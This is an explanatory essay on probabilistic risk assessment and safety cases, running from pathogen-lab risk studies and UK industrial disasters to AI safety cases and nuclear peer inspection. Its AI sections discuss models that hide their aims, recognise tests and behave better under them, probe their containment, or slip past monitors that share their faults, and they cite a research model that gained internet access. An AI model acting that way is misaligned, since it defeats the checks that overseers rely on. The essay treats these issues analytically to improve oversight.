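Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens resemble reactors in that physical barriers, such as sealed rooms, filtered exhaust air and protective clothing, separate a hazardous material from the public, and serious escapes are rare. American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, from 1 for microbes that rarely make anyone ill to 4 for deadly agents with no treatment. The level depends on the organism, and assigning it does not require calculating the probability of an escape. Since 2010 the US government has twice paid for such calculations, first for a planned laboratory in Kansas and then for research that makes viruses more dangerous.

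### The Kansas laboratory

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely affects people but spreads quickly among cattle, pigs and sheep. The United States has been free of it since 1929 and has barred research on the live virus from the mainland since 1937, so government scientists have studied it on Plum Island, off Long Island in New York. In January 2009 the Department of Homeland Security chose Manhattan, Kansas, as the site of a replacement, the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility. About a tenth of American cattle live within 200 miles of the site. After government auditors questioned the department's analysis, Congress withheld construction money until the department had assessed the site's risks and the National Research Council had reviewed the assessment.

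The first assessment, in 2010, implied a 70 percent chance that the virus would escape and start an outbreak during the laboratory's 50-year life, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012). The reviewers thought even this could be too low. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) found that the analysts had left out the daily cleaning of large-animal rooms and the nearby veterinary clinics and football stadium. Congress withheld the money again and ordered a second assessment.

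| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over 50 years | 70 percent | 0.11 percent |
| Chance per year | about 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| What the figure covers | Outbreaks from the two riskiest scenarios | Releases from 142 possible events |
| Most likely causes | Contaminated objects, and workers without respiratory protection | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

The estimated yearly risk had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Some of the improvement may have been real, because the architects had by then completed 65 percent of the design and strengthened the building against tornadoes. The reviewers welcomed the analysts' adoption of event trees and other standard methods of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), but concluded that much of the fall came from optimistic assumptions.

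The 2012 analysts estimated that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely than ordinary operations to release foot-and-mouth virus from the Kansas laboratory. By their estimate, all the mistakes and breakdowns of daily work would cause about one release in a million years. The virus escaped from containment at Plum Island in 1978 and from the Pirbright site in England in 2007. Even if 20 such laboratories had each operated for 50 years (a generous guess), two escapes would mean one release per laboratory every 500 years. The Kansas laboratory may well be safer than those two, but the analysts needed strong evidence to show that it was 2,000 times safer.

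They had assumed, with little justification, that in at least one type of accident the Kansas staff would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled workers elsewhere. They had also treated all events as independent, although a tired or badly trained worker may make several mistakes in a row. The Reactor Safety Study had already allowed for linked human errors in 1975. Biases compound when probabilities are multiplied, so if four probabilities are each ten times too low, their product is 10,000 times too low.

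The reviewers thought that the estimates for natural disasters were too high. The analysts had based their earthquake estimates on slow ground shaking, which matters more for tall buildings, and this made damaging earthquakes seem perhaps 20 times too frequent. They had also assumed that any tornado above a certain wind speed would release all the virus available. The assessment therefore probably ranked the dangers wrongly, which is a serious failure because ranking dangers is what PRA is supposed to do best. A manager who relied on it might have spent money on stronger walls that would have been better spent on training.

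The National Research Council called the second assessment an "insufficient basis" for judging the laboratory's risks. But it also found the design sound and warned that flaws in the risk assessment did not imply flaws in the building. The government went ahead with construction and held an opening ceremony in 2023.

The reviewers rejected the idea that laboratories were too complex for probabilistic risk assessment. They considered the method mature enough, citing NASA among others, and thought their expectations were ordinary. They did roughly what peer reviewers do for a nuclear plant, but they had no consensus standard for laboratories to check the work against.

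### Gryphon Scientific's analysis

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease. Supporters say this work helps scientists develop vaccines and recognize dangerous strains in nature. Public concern grew after 2011, when two teams announced that they had made a deadly bird flu spread between ferrets. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for some of this research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, according to the page for Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016). The National Institutes of Health hired Gryphon, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits. The contract was worth $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

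Gryphon borrowed directly from reactor engineers. The methods chapter in the bibliography of Gryphon Scientific's *Risk & Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook*, alongside a guide from the chemical industry. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, describes a calculation in three stages, which roughly correspond to the three levels of a reactor PRA:

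risk = (chance of an infection outside containment) × (chance that the outbreak escapes local control) × (harm from a global outbreak)

The analysts used fault trees to estimate the likelihood of a laboratory infection. To estimate the chance that an infection would start a local outbreak, they simulated chains of infection in which each patient infects a random number of others and the chain may die out. They used a standard epidemic model to estimate the chance that a local outbreak would spread worldwide. For seasonal influenza, they estimated that about 2 percent of laboratory infections would start a local outbreak and about 20 percent of those outbreaks would spread worldwide, so about 1 laboratory infection in 250 would lead to a global epidemic.

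Human error was the main source of risk in the first stage, leading up to an exposure. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) reports that an exhaust fan was about 30 times less likely to fail than a worker was to respond wrongly to the resulting airflow alarm. Workers also affect what happens after an exposure, because one who reports it at once and stays isolated will probably infect nobody else.

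The analysts had very little evidence on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. The only direct measurements they found came from a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They took most of their error rates from nuclear power and aerospace, where researchers have studied human reliability for decades. Their approach was more careful than that of the 2012 Kansas assessment, which used one rate for every kind of error. But nobody knows how well these rates apply to a scientist who may be handling a struggling animal in thick gloves, since reactor operators follow written procedures in a control room and practice emergencies on a simulator.

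### Ratios instead of rates

NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but Ritterson and Casagrande say they could provide only relative risks because data were missing. The United States had no comprehensive system for recording laboratory accidents and near misses, and officials did not know how many high-containment laboratories were operating.

Ratios avoid part of this problem. A worker will presumably overfill a tube equally often whichever virus is in it. If that happens at an unknown rate *h*, and the chance that it causes an infection is *a* for one virus and *b* for another, then

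(h × a) ÷ (h × b) = a ÷ b

and the analyst doesn't need to know *h*.

| Virus | Biosafety level | Chance of a laboratory infection, relative to seasonal influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal influenza | 2 | 1 |
| Avian influenza (mostly infections of birds) | 3 | 0.43 (0.21 to 0.90) |
| Pandemic influenza | 3 | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.15) |
| SARS | 3 | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.04) |
| MERS | 3 | 0.01 (0.006 to 0.02) |

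The narrow ranges cover only the uncertainties that the analysts put into the model. The unknown rate cancels out only if people make the same mistakes in both laboratories, which is less likely when one has stricter precautions.

A ratio also can't show whether either risk is acceptable. For pandemic influenza, Gryphon's summary used as its baseline the 1918 virus, which killed tens of millions of people. At a meeting of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on such research, the public health expert Tom Inglesby objected that the 1918 virus should not become the threshold of acceptable risk (minutes in NSABB, 2016). Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, replied that readers could use the full report to compare any strains they liked.

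### One pandemic in 750 to 5,000 years

Gryphon did include a rough absolute estimate. Its analysts knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, but supposed that three might have gone unnoticed. That is 0.0015 infections per laboratory per year, and for all 100 laboratories it gives

100 × 0.0015 × 0.004 = 0.0006 global epidemics per year

or about one in 1,700 years. Gryphon gave a range of 750 to 5,000 years. Three was not an absurd guess. If there really were no infections in 2,000 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.0015 at 95 percent confidence. But a mild case of influenza is easy to miss, or to blame on a family member, so the true number could also have been higher than three.

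Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, argued that such long intervals can fool people into thinking the research is safe. Klotz considered a laboratory that works on a deadly airborne influenza strain and takes the precautions used for SARS. Based on Gryphon's figures, the laboratory had a 1.8 in 10 million chance of starting a pandemic each year. If the pandemic killed 90 million people, the average toll would be about 16 deaths per laboratory per year. Klotz pointed out that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill that many people.

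Klotz was right that an interval in years does not measure the number of deaths. But the estimate of 16 deaths depends on the same guess of three infections, and on applying the results for seasonal influenza to a different virus. Klotz suspected that the answer could be 50 times too low. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, thought Gryphon had overstated the risk by ignoring the extra precautions in laboratories like his. Casagrande rightly told the board that the absolute estimates were the weakest part of the study and should not be the basis for policy.

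The case for these exercises is stronger when they are used to find weak points. The board's working group called Gryphon's analysis thorough and rigorous despite its limits. The comparison of fans and alarms suggests that a laboratory may gain more from practicing its response to alarms than from buying a spare fan. Gryphon's staff also found useful precautions on their visits to laboratories that were little known elsewhere, such as a separate clinic entrance for workers who might be infected. Such findings are useful to managers, although nobody has shown how many accidents they prevented.

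### Contagion and deliberate misuse

In reactor accidents, releasing twice as much caesium causes roughly twice as many cancers, and the plume thins out as it travels. A virus multiplies instead. If each patient infects 0.9 others on average, one case leads to an expected total of

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 cases

and the outbreak ends. If each patient infects 1.5 others, the tenth round of infections has about 58 cases and the twentieth more than 3,000, until immunity or changes in behavior slow the spread. A modest error in this one number can therefore make the difference between a local incident and a pandemic. Casagrande warned that nobody can calculate it for people from experiments on animals. It also depends on how people behave once they hear about the outbreak.

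Deliberate misuse is even harder to fit into a fault tree, which treats failures as chance events. A thief chooses the weakest point and may disable several barriers at once. Both Kansas assessments excluded malicious acts, much as the Reactor Safety Study had.

Gryphon's analysts estimated how often such an act would have to succeed to be as dangerous as accidents. If somebody covertly infected a member of the public, once in 50 to 200 years would be enough, because a person infected in secret is not covered by the health checks and isolation rules that apply to laboratory workers. Estimating this threshold is a sensible way to decide how much attention a threat deserves when nobody can estimate its probability.

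Publishing results adds a risk that an assessment of a single laboratory cannot cover. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told the board that other scientists might repeat an experiment in laboratories with weaker safeguards.

### US policy from 2017 to 2026

Gryphon had concluded that the most dangerous likely product of this research would be an influenza virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of the people it infected. The board decided that only a small subset of experiments needed extra oversight. Its draft criteria covered pathogens that were highly transmissible, highly virulent and likely to resist control measures. Relman argued that the last condition was irrelevant if a virus spread easily enough, and the board's final recommendations, issued in May 2016, no longer included it as a separate test.

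White House guidance in January 2017 kept the other two criteria. NIH lifted the funding pause that December, when its parent department adopted a review process. Reviewers had to judge whether an experiment's benefits justified its risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The process set no numerical limit on risk, so Gryphon's work influenced which experiments the government would review more than which it would approve.

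The board had also recommended a national database of accidents and near misses, partly at Gryphon's urging, but the 2017 guidance did not address it. Ritterson and Casagrande asked for about $5 million a year for biosafety research and accident tracking, or 0.1% of the budget of the NIH's infectious disease institute. Without such data, future analysts would have to guess at the same rates.

A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to replace it and to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The replacement appeared in July 2026. It applies to all pathogens and bans federal funding for seven categories of research, including work that could make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading immunity, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. An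 independent board, rather than the funding agencies, will review other projects that may be dangerous. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for five years. The government would need new legislation to cover privately funded research.

Moving the reviews away from the funding agencies addresses a complaint that Relman made at a 2016 meeting, where an audience member had proposed a single overseer modeled on nuclear regulation. The bans resemble the older, deterministic side of reactor safety, since officials can apply a fixed rule without estimating a probability. This is appealing for "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, which the policy also bans. Nobody has made such an organism, so there is no accident record from which to estimate a probability.

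A fixed rule still needs a clear boundary. Even some scientists who favor tighter regulation fear that vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Agencies had 120 days, until late November 2026, to publish detailed instructions, while 40 projects that NIH suspended in 2025 remained on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so even a rough ranking of risks might have put many of them near the bottom.

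## Safety cases, from British reactors to AI models

Besides issuing bans and fixed rules, a regulator who distrusts risk estimates can require the owner of a dangerous plant to argue in writing that it is safe. British regulators do this, and then look for flaws in the argument. Engineers call the document a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Since 2024, AI researchers and companies have been trying to write safety cases for frontier AI models.

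### A duty to persuade

Britain began licensing commercial nuclear sites in 1959, two years after a reactor fire at Windscale spread radioactive iodine across the north of England. *Regulatory reform*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec, traces the idea of the safety case to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. The inspectors published general principles instead of detailed design rules, and owners had to show that their plants met those principles. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now does the inspectors' job. It still lets the owner decide what a safety case contains and how detailed it is, but a license condition requires an adequate case for any operation that could affect safety.

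When owners have to follow a list of rules, they can stop once they have done everything on it, and the regulator is responsible for any danger the list misses. The British system makes the owner responsible for those dangers, which makes sense because the owner usually knows the plant best. But the regulator then needs staff who can argue with the owner's experts, and a company with good writers can make a weak plant look safer than it is.

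Regulators next applied this approach to chemical companies. An explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974, and in 1976 a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of toxic dioxin. Allison (1995) recounts that Seveso led to a European directive, strongly influenced by British ideas, and then to British regulations in 1984. Manufacturers had to write a safety report describing their dangerous substances, their installation and how they managed it. Oil platforms in the North Sea stayed under a separate system of detailed rules.

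### Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, maintenance workers on the Piper Alpha platform, off the Scottish coast, removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know this, and when the other pump failed, they started the one without the valve. Gas leaked past the plate and exploded. The platform's firewalls could not withstand a blast, and its fire pumps were set to manual to protect divers. Nearby platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the connected pipelines. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom died from smoke in the living quarters while they waited for helicopters that could not land.

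Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. He learned that a consultant had warned the operator, Occidental, that a fire fed by the gas pipelines would be almost impossible to fight, but managers had not pursued the warning because they thought such a fire too unlikely. A government inspector had visited the platform weeks before the disaster and found little wrong. In his 1990 report, Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case and that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) take over safety regulation from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production.

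Barrell (1992), the head of HSE's new offshore division, observed in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that it often takes a major accident to make governments and companies notice such shortcomings. Regulations issued that year made it illegal to run a platform without a safety case that HSE had accepted. Operators had to identify what could cause a major accident and show that they had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. They also had to use a quantitative risk assessment to show that the crew would have a refuge from fire and smoke. HSE expected the refuge to fail no more than once in 1,000 years. If 200 platforms only just met that standard, one refuge would fail about every five years.

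The method needed some adjustment for use at sea. Mansfield (1992) thought the basic principles applied offshore as well as onshore, but warned that differences in working practices and safety culture could matter as much as physical differences. Operators finished putting the system in place in November 1995, according to Baily's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (1996).

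It is hard to tell how much the safety cases helped. An interim evaluation by HSE (1995) drew on five studies, but it came far too early to show an effect on rare disasters. No accident on a British platform since 1988 has come close to Piper Alpha's death toll. But Piper Alpha was the only such disaster in the first 21 years of British offshore production, and at that rate there would still be about a 16 percent chance of no such disaster in the next 38 years. Cullen's inquiry also led to many other changes that may have helped.

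### How the argument fits together

Consider again the illustrative reactor with two diesel generators. A small part of its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The plant can lose outside power without undue danger to the public |
| Context | This site, at full power; the owner's limit for such accidents is 30 core melts per million years |
| Sub-claim A | Each generator starts at least 95 percent of the time |
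| Evidence for A | 20 failures in 400 test starts |
| Sub-claim B | At most a tenth of generator failures have a shared cause |
| Evidence for B | Failure records from similar plants; an inspection of the generator rooms |
| Sub-claim C | If both generators fail, somebody restores power in time in nine cases out of ten |
| Evidence for C | Repair times after past power cuts |
| Argument | A PRA combines A, B and C and gives 21 core melts per million years, which is below the limit |
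| Recorded doubt | The records include no storm surge high enough to flood both generators |

The PRA is only one piece of evidence in the safety case. It provides the figure of 21 in a million, while the safety case must show why that figure is credible and why it is good enough. A safety case can also include evidence that does not fit into a PRA, such as how carefully the designers checked their work, and some safety cases contain no probabilities at all.

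The recorded doubt may be the most useful line in the table. The once-in-10,000-years surge from the earlier examples alone would exceed the owner's limit and make the top claim false. An owner that writes down the doubt has to investigate it or explain why not. Smaller doubts also add up. If the owner is 95 percent sure of each of three independent sub-claims, it can be only 86 percent sure of all three. With 20 sub-claims, its confidence in all of them falls to 36 percent.

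### Defense, rail and driverless cars

Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted safety cases for its ships, aircraft and weapons in the 1990s, and many AI researchers now use the definition of a safety case from its 2007 standard. Railways adopted them in 1994, when the government was breaking up the national rail company and needed assurance that each new operator could run trains safely.

In 1999 a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit another head-on, killing 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years, although the track owner and the train company both held accepted safety cases. Cullen led part of the inquiry into this crash as well. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes his reminder that safety cases were supposed to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".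 In 2006 Britain replaced railway safety cases with a system of safety certificates.

In 2020, the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a consensus standard for self-driving cars. It requires the developer to write a safety case that covers a long list of topics, or explains why a topic does not apply, and an independent assessor checks it. The standard does not specify how far a car's sensors must reach or how quickly the car must brake. The list of topics is meant to remind developers of hazards they might forget, which a free-form argument does not do.

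Developers also have to choose measurements that would reveal a false claim after the cars are on the road. For example, if the safety case claims that the car detects cyclists at 50 meters, the developer should keep counting the times it detects them only when they are closer. Developers can then correct the safety case, which is important for a machine that learned to drive partly from examples.

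### The Nimrod review

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct. The aircraft had a safety case, and Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, considered it the best opportunity to prevent the fire.

The safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to passages from Haddon-Cave's 2009 report in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did much of the work. Haddon-Cave found that the company had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. It had left the risk of fire near the hot duct both open and unclassified.

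Haddon-Cave thought incompetence was only part of the explanation. Nimrods had flown for 30 years, and Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his finding that people widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". Because people had already assumed the conclusion, the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has made the related criticism that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

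In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that military safety cases in general were too long, obscurely written and routinely outsourced, with too little input from the people who operated the equipment. He had recommended renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and proportionate to the danger. He had also recommended that the organization using the equipment write them itself.

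The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, according to another of his speeches (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*), but the Ministry of Defence did not adopt the new name. The name probably matters little, because a contractor can fill in a risk case with as little thought as a safety case. It matters more who writes the document and whether anyone is prepared to act on an unfavourable finding.

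Sujan et al. (2016) surveyed the use of safety cases in six British industries and cited studies that found little evidence of their effectiveness as a regulatory tool. The six industries' adoption of safety cases nevertheless helped persuade AI researchers to try them.

### Proposals for AI

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, applies the idea to AI and describes four kinds of argument that a developer could make. The simplest is that a model cannot cause a catastrophe even if it tries. If it could, the developer might argue that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. The fourth kind relies on the judgment of other AI systems that have proved credible, and Clymer and colleagues expected that developers might eventually need it.

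Later in 2024, Buhl, Sett and colleagues explained in *Safety cases for frontier AI* how a company or regulator could use such a document. The system counts as unsafe unless the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. In their sketch, a company argues that its new model lacks certain dangerous abilities. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and for some further training. If the model improves beyond that, the company has to write a new case.

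The sketch defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. A developer could not confirm from operating records that a system's risk is below this threshold, because showing it with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million years without an event. Nobody knows how to convert a model's failure on a hacking test into a probability that small either. Buhl and colleagues did not claim that the sketch would be good enough for a real system, but it shows how easily a safety case can use precise numbers from reactor safety without the data to support them.

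The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, began a research program on safety cases in 2024. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, described how safety cases could support the safety commitments that AI companies had made, and listed unsolved problems. The institute's researchers and their collaborators also wrote partial examples of safety cases. One is an argument that a model lacks the skills for a serious cyberattack. Another covers a model that might be hostile. A red team (people who play the attacker) tries to make the model steal data, and the developer argues that controls that stop the red team will also stop the model.

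*Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), by Apollo Research and researchers from the institute and elsewhere, dealt with models that hide their abilities and aims from their developers, which is the hardest case for any argument that relies on tests.

### "Clear, Compelling Arguments"

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, researchers in the older tradition, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not much of the method behind it. All three work at the University of York, where Tim Kelly developed the notation that engineers commonly use to diagram safety arguments. By 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in that notation.

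Their objection starts with the reason AI researchers recommend safety cases, which is that the method has worked in dangerous industries. If the AI version leaves out the techniques those industries use, that success is no longer a reason to expect it to work.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the biggest omission in AI safety cases is everything that happens before release. A traditional safety case covers a machine from its design until its owner scraps it. Most AI safety cases start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found no serious problems. An airliner is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design and can explain them, not merely because it passed tests such as having birds fired into its engines.

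They also find fault with individual papers:

- Clymer and colleagues suggested turning good safety arguments into fixed standards, although safety cases were meant to replace rigid rules.
- The same paper suggested reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Haddon-Cave had proposed risk cases as a replacement, and the Ministry of Defence had rejected them.
- One example by the institute's collaborators supports a claim that a model poses no new risk of cyberattack directly with test results. It skips the argument for why those results are sufficient.
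- AI researchers often consider only catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues set the bar at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which leaves it unclear whether a badly chosen goal counts as a hazard before it does that much harm.
- Hilton and colleagues propose separate cases for stages such as pretraining, where a model first learns from huge amounts of text. Decisions at one stage affect the others, so separate cases could miss problems that arise between them.

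A missing step between a test result and a claim is serious, because the step may be wrong. The history of risk cases matters less. Clymer and colleagues wanted somebody to write the strongest argument that a system is dangerous, which is a sensible precaution against what happened with the Nimrod, regardless of what the Ministry of Defence thought of a similar name.

The top claim in Feakins and colleagues' own example is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that claim, they consider two dangers: a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and one that pretends to share its developers' goals. For each, they ask what the developer did during development, at release and afterward, and attach evidence to every answer. For weapons, the developer would first try to remove dangerous material from the training data. Since it cannot remove everything,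 it would also train the model to refuse harmful requests and would add further safeguards. A named person would then accept the remaining risk.

They also run into difficulty with extreme harm. They note that if a model has any chance of destroying humanity, the severity seems infinite. They suggest the British ALARP principle, but if the harm is infinite, no cost is grossly disproportionate. The principle works better with finite numbers. A 1-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is 8,000 deaths on average. At the £2 million per death used in the earlier valve example, a developer ought to spend at least £16 billion to eliminate that risk.

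The weakness of the York proposal is its comparison with aircraft. Engineers can use physics to explain why a wing holds. An AI developer chooses the data and the training method, but neither choice explains why the finished model behaves as it does. So the developer's evidence that training worked is usually another test. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a new training method reduced covert misbehavior from over 10 percent of tests to under 1 percent. The same research found that models often noticed they were being tested, which made them behave better.

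### What OpenAI requires

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already mentioned safety cases in their safety policies when OpenAI adopted the idea in the fall of 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes models harder to analyze than aircraft or reactors.

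According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the guidelines require someone from another team to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk independently. The training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a priority alarm in time, training pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected training takes effect.

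In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before public release. The plan applies defense in depth to each stage. During research, models train without live internet access, and monitoring automatically stops the work if a model gets online (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

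The written dissent and the vetoes are good remedies for the faults in the Nimrod safety case, because they give someone the job of finding flaws in the argument and someone else the power to act on them. OpenAI also writes its own cases, as Haddon-Cave wanted. But a British reactor owner has to persuade an outside regulator, while the OpenAI executives with vetoes work for the company that wants to train the model. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that, to bring in outsiders, OpenAI has started giving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce a secure place on site to evaluate its models and safeguards. These organizations can find flaws but don't have the vetoes, which belong to the executives.

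The program also lost some of its experts in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, and Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had been lead authors of earlier AI safety case papers. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three maintain that they acted within the company's norms. They worry that the dismissals will make other employees afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside auditors.

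### Arguing about a system that nobody fully designed

A developer who cannot explain why a model behaves well can still base a safety case on the equipment around it. Engineers can design and test sandboxes (sealed-off computers where a model runs), alarms and emergency stops with ordinary methods. Similarly, when the British reactor designers could not prove software reliable, they backed it up with something simpler.

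The approach has two limits. First, a capable model might look for weak points in its containment, which a reactor does not do, so the developer has to show that the barrier can resist an intelligent attacker. Second, companies increasingly use AI models as monitors, and a monitor with similar training may share the faults of the model it watches, which is a common-cause failure. If a model tries something dangerous 100 times and the monitor misses 1 percent of attempts at random, one attempt gets through on average. If the monitor instead misses every attempt of one particular kind, and the model happens to use only that kind, all 100 get through.

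Claims about the model itself depend on how well tests predict its behavior in use. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is deceptive, meaning it would misbehave in use but hide this in tests. The model then passes 10,000 tests.

- If a deceptive model would recognize every test, it would pass as reliably as an honest one. The evaluator has learned nothing, and the chance is still 10 percent.
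- If a deceptive model would fail to recognize one test in 1,000, and would misbehave in it, its chance of passing all 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000. The evaluator can reduce the 10 percent to about 5 in a million.

The same test results can therefore be worthless or very strong evidence, depending on a number that is not in the results. The second calculation also assumes that the model recognizes or misses each test independently. If all the tests share some sign, such as an unrealistic company name, a model that has learned the sign will recognize them all. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models notice tests and adjust their behavior. A safety case that relies on tests needs that evidence as much as it needs the test scores.

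Other engineers have dealt with machines that behave differently under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because the company had programmed them to detect the tests. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models while they do real work, which many developers do partly by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer.

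That evidence is getting weaker. Korbak and colleagues warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and that nobody yet knows how to safely develop or deploy a model that can't be monitored. A safety case would record this as a doubt about the claim that monitoring catches dangerous behavior. If the doubt grew large enough, the claim would fail, and OpenAI's own guidelines would call for a pause.

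## Peer inspection after Three Mile Island, and its copies in oil and AI

People who run similar equipment elsewhere often know better than outside assessors where to look for flaws in a company's safety arguments. Since 1979, American nuclear utilities have inspected one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that no law required them to create. Oil companies copied part of this system after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, and AI companies are now planning their own standards body.

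### What the Kemeny Commission found

After the accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission blamed "people-related problems" more than equipment, according to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. The plant's operators had received all the training the NRC required, but the commission called those requirements "shallow", Time's *Energy* reported. The commission also thought the NRC had so many rules that companies concentrated on complying with them and neglected safety as a whole.

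The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* recommended strict government standards but warned that meeting them would not guarantee safety. The commission also wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence." According to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026), the utilities had already created INPO without federal direction, and the commission then noted that it could be a suitable body for the job.

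They also had a specific failure to correct, because nobody had made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island heard about an earlier incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the open valve in about 20 minutes, and the reactor was at low power, so no harm resulted.

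### How peers inspect a plant

About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people, some of them permanent INPO staff and others from other plants, to each plant for two weeks. The team watches operators and maintenance crews at work and questions their managers. When it finds a serious gap, it writes up the gap and its causes, and INPO follows the plant's efforts to fix it. INPO has about 300 employees and another 60 on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with one of its executives.

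INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but reads them out at meetings of the chief executives of all the utilities. The executives must attend, and those with poor ratings have to explain themselves to the others, according to a 2010 Reuters report in Claims Journal. In the same report, the chairman of one utility said he always knew how his two reactors were doing but was less sure about his coal plants.

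Between visits, INPO collects data from every plant and decides how closely to watch each one. It also sends out reports on equipment failures and mistakes, with recommendations for other plants, so a warning like the one from Davis-Besse would now reach every control room in the country.

INPO is linked to federal regulation through training. An independent board accredits each utility's training programs for six years at a time. Five members decide each case, and three must come from outside the utilities. The NRC accepts this accreditation as evidence that a plant meets the agency's training rule, and checks the accreditation process every year.

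Secrecy makes it easier for managers to admit problems, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the inspectors are strict. A federal appeals court protected this secrecy in 1992, when it let the NRC withhold INPO reports that a public interest group had requested.

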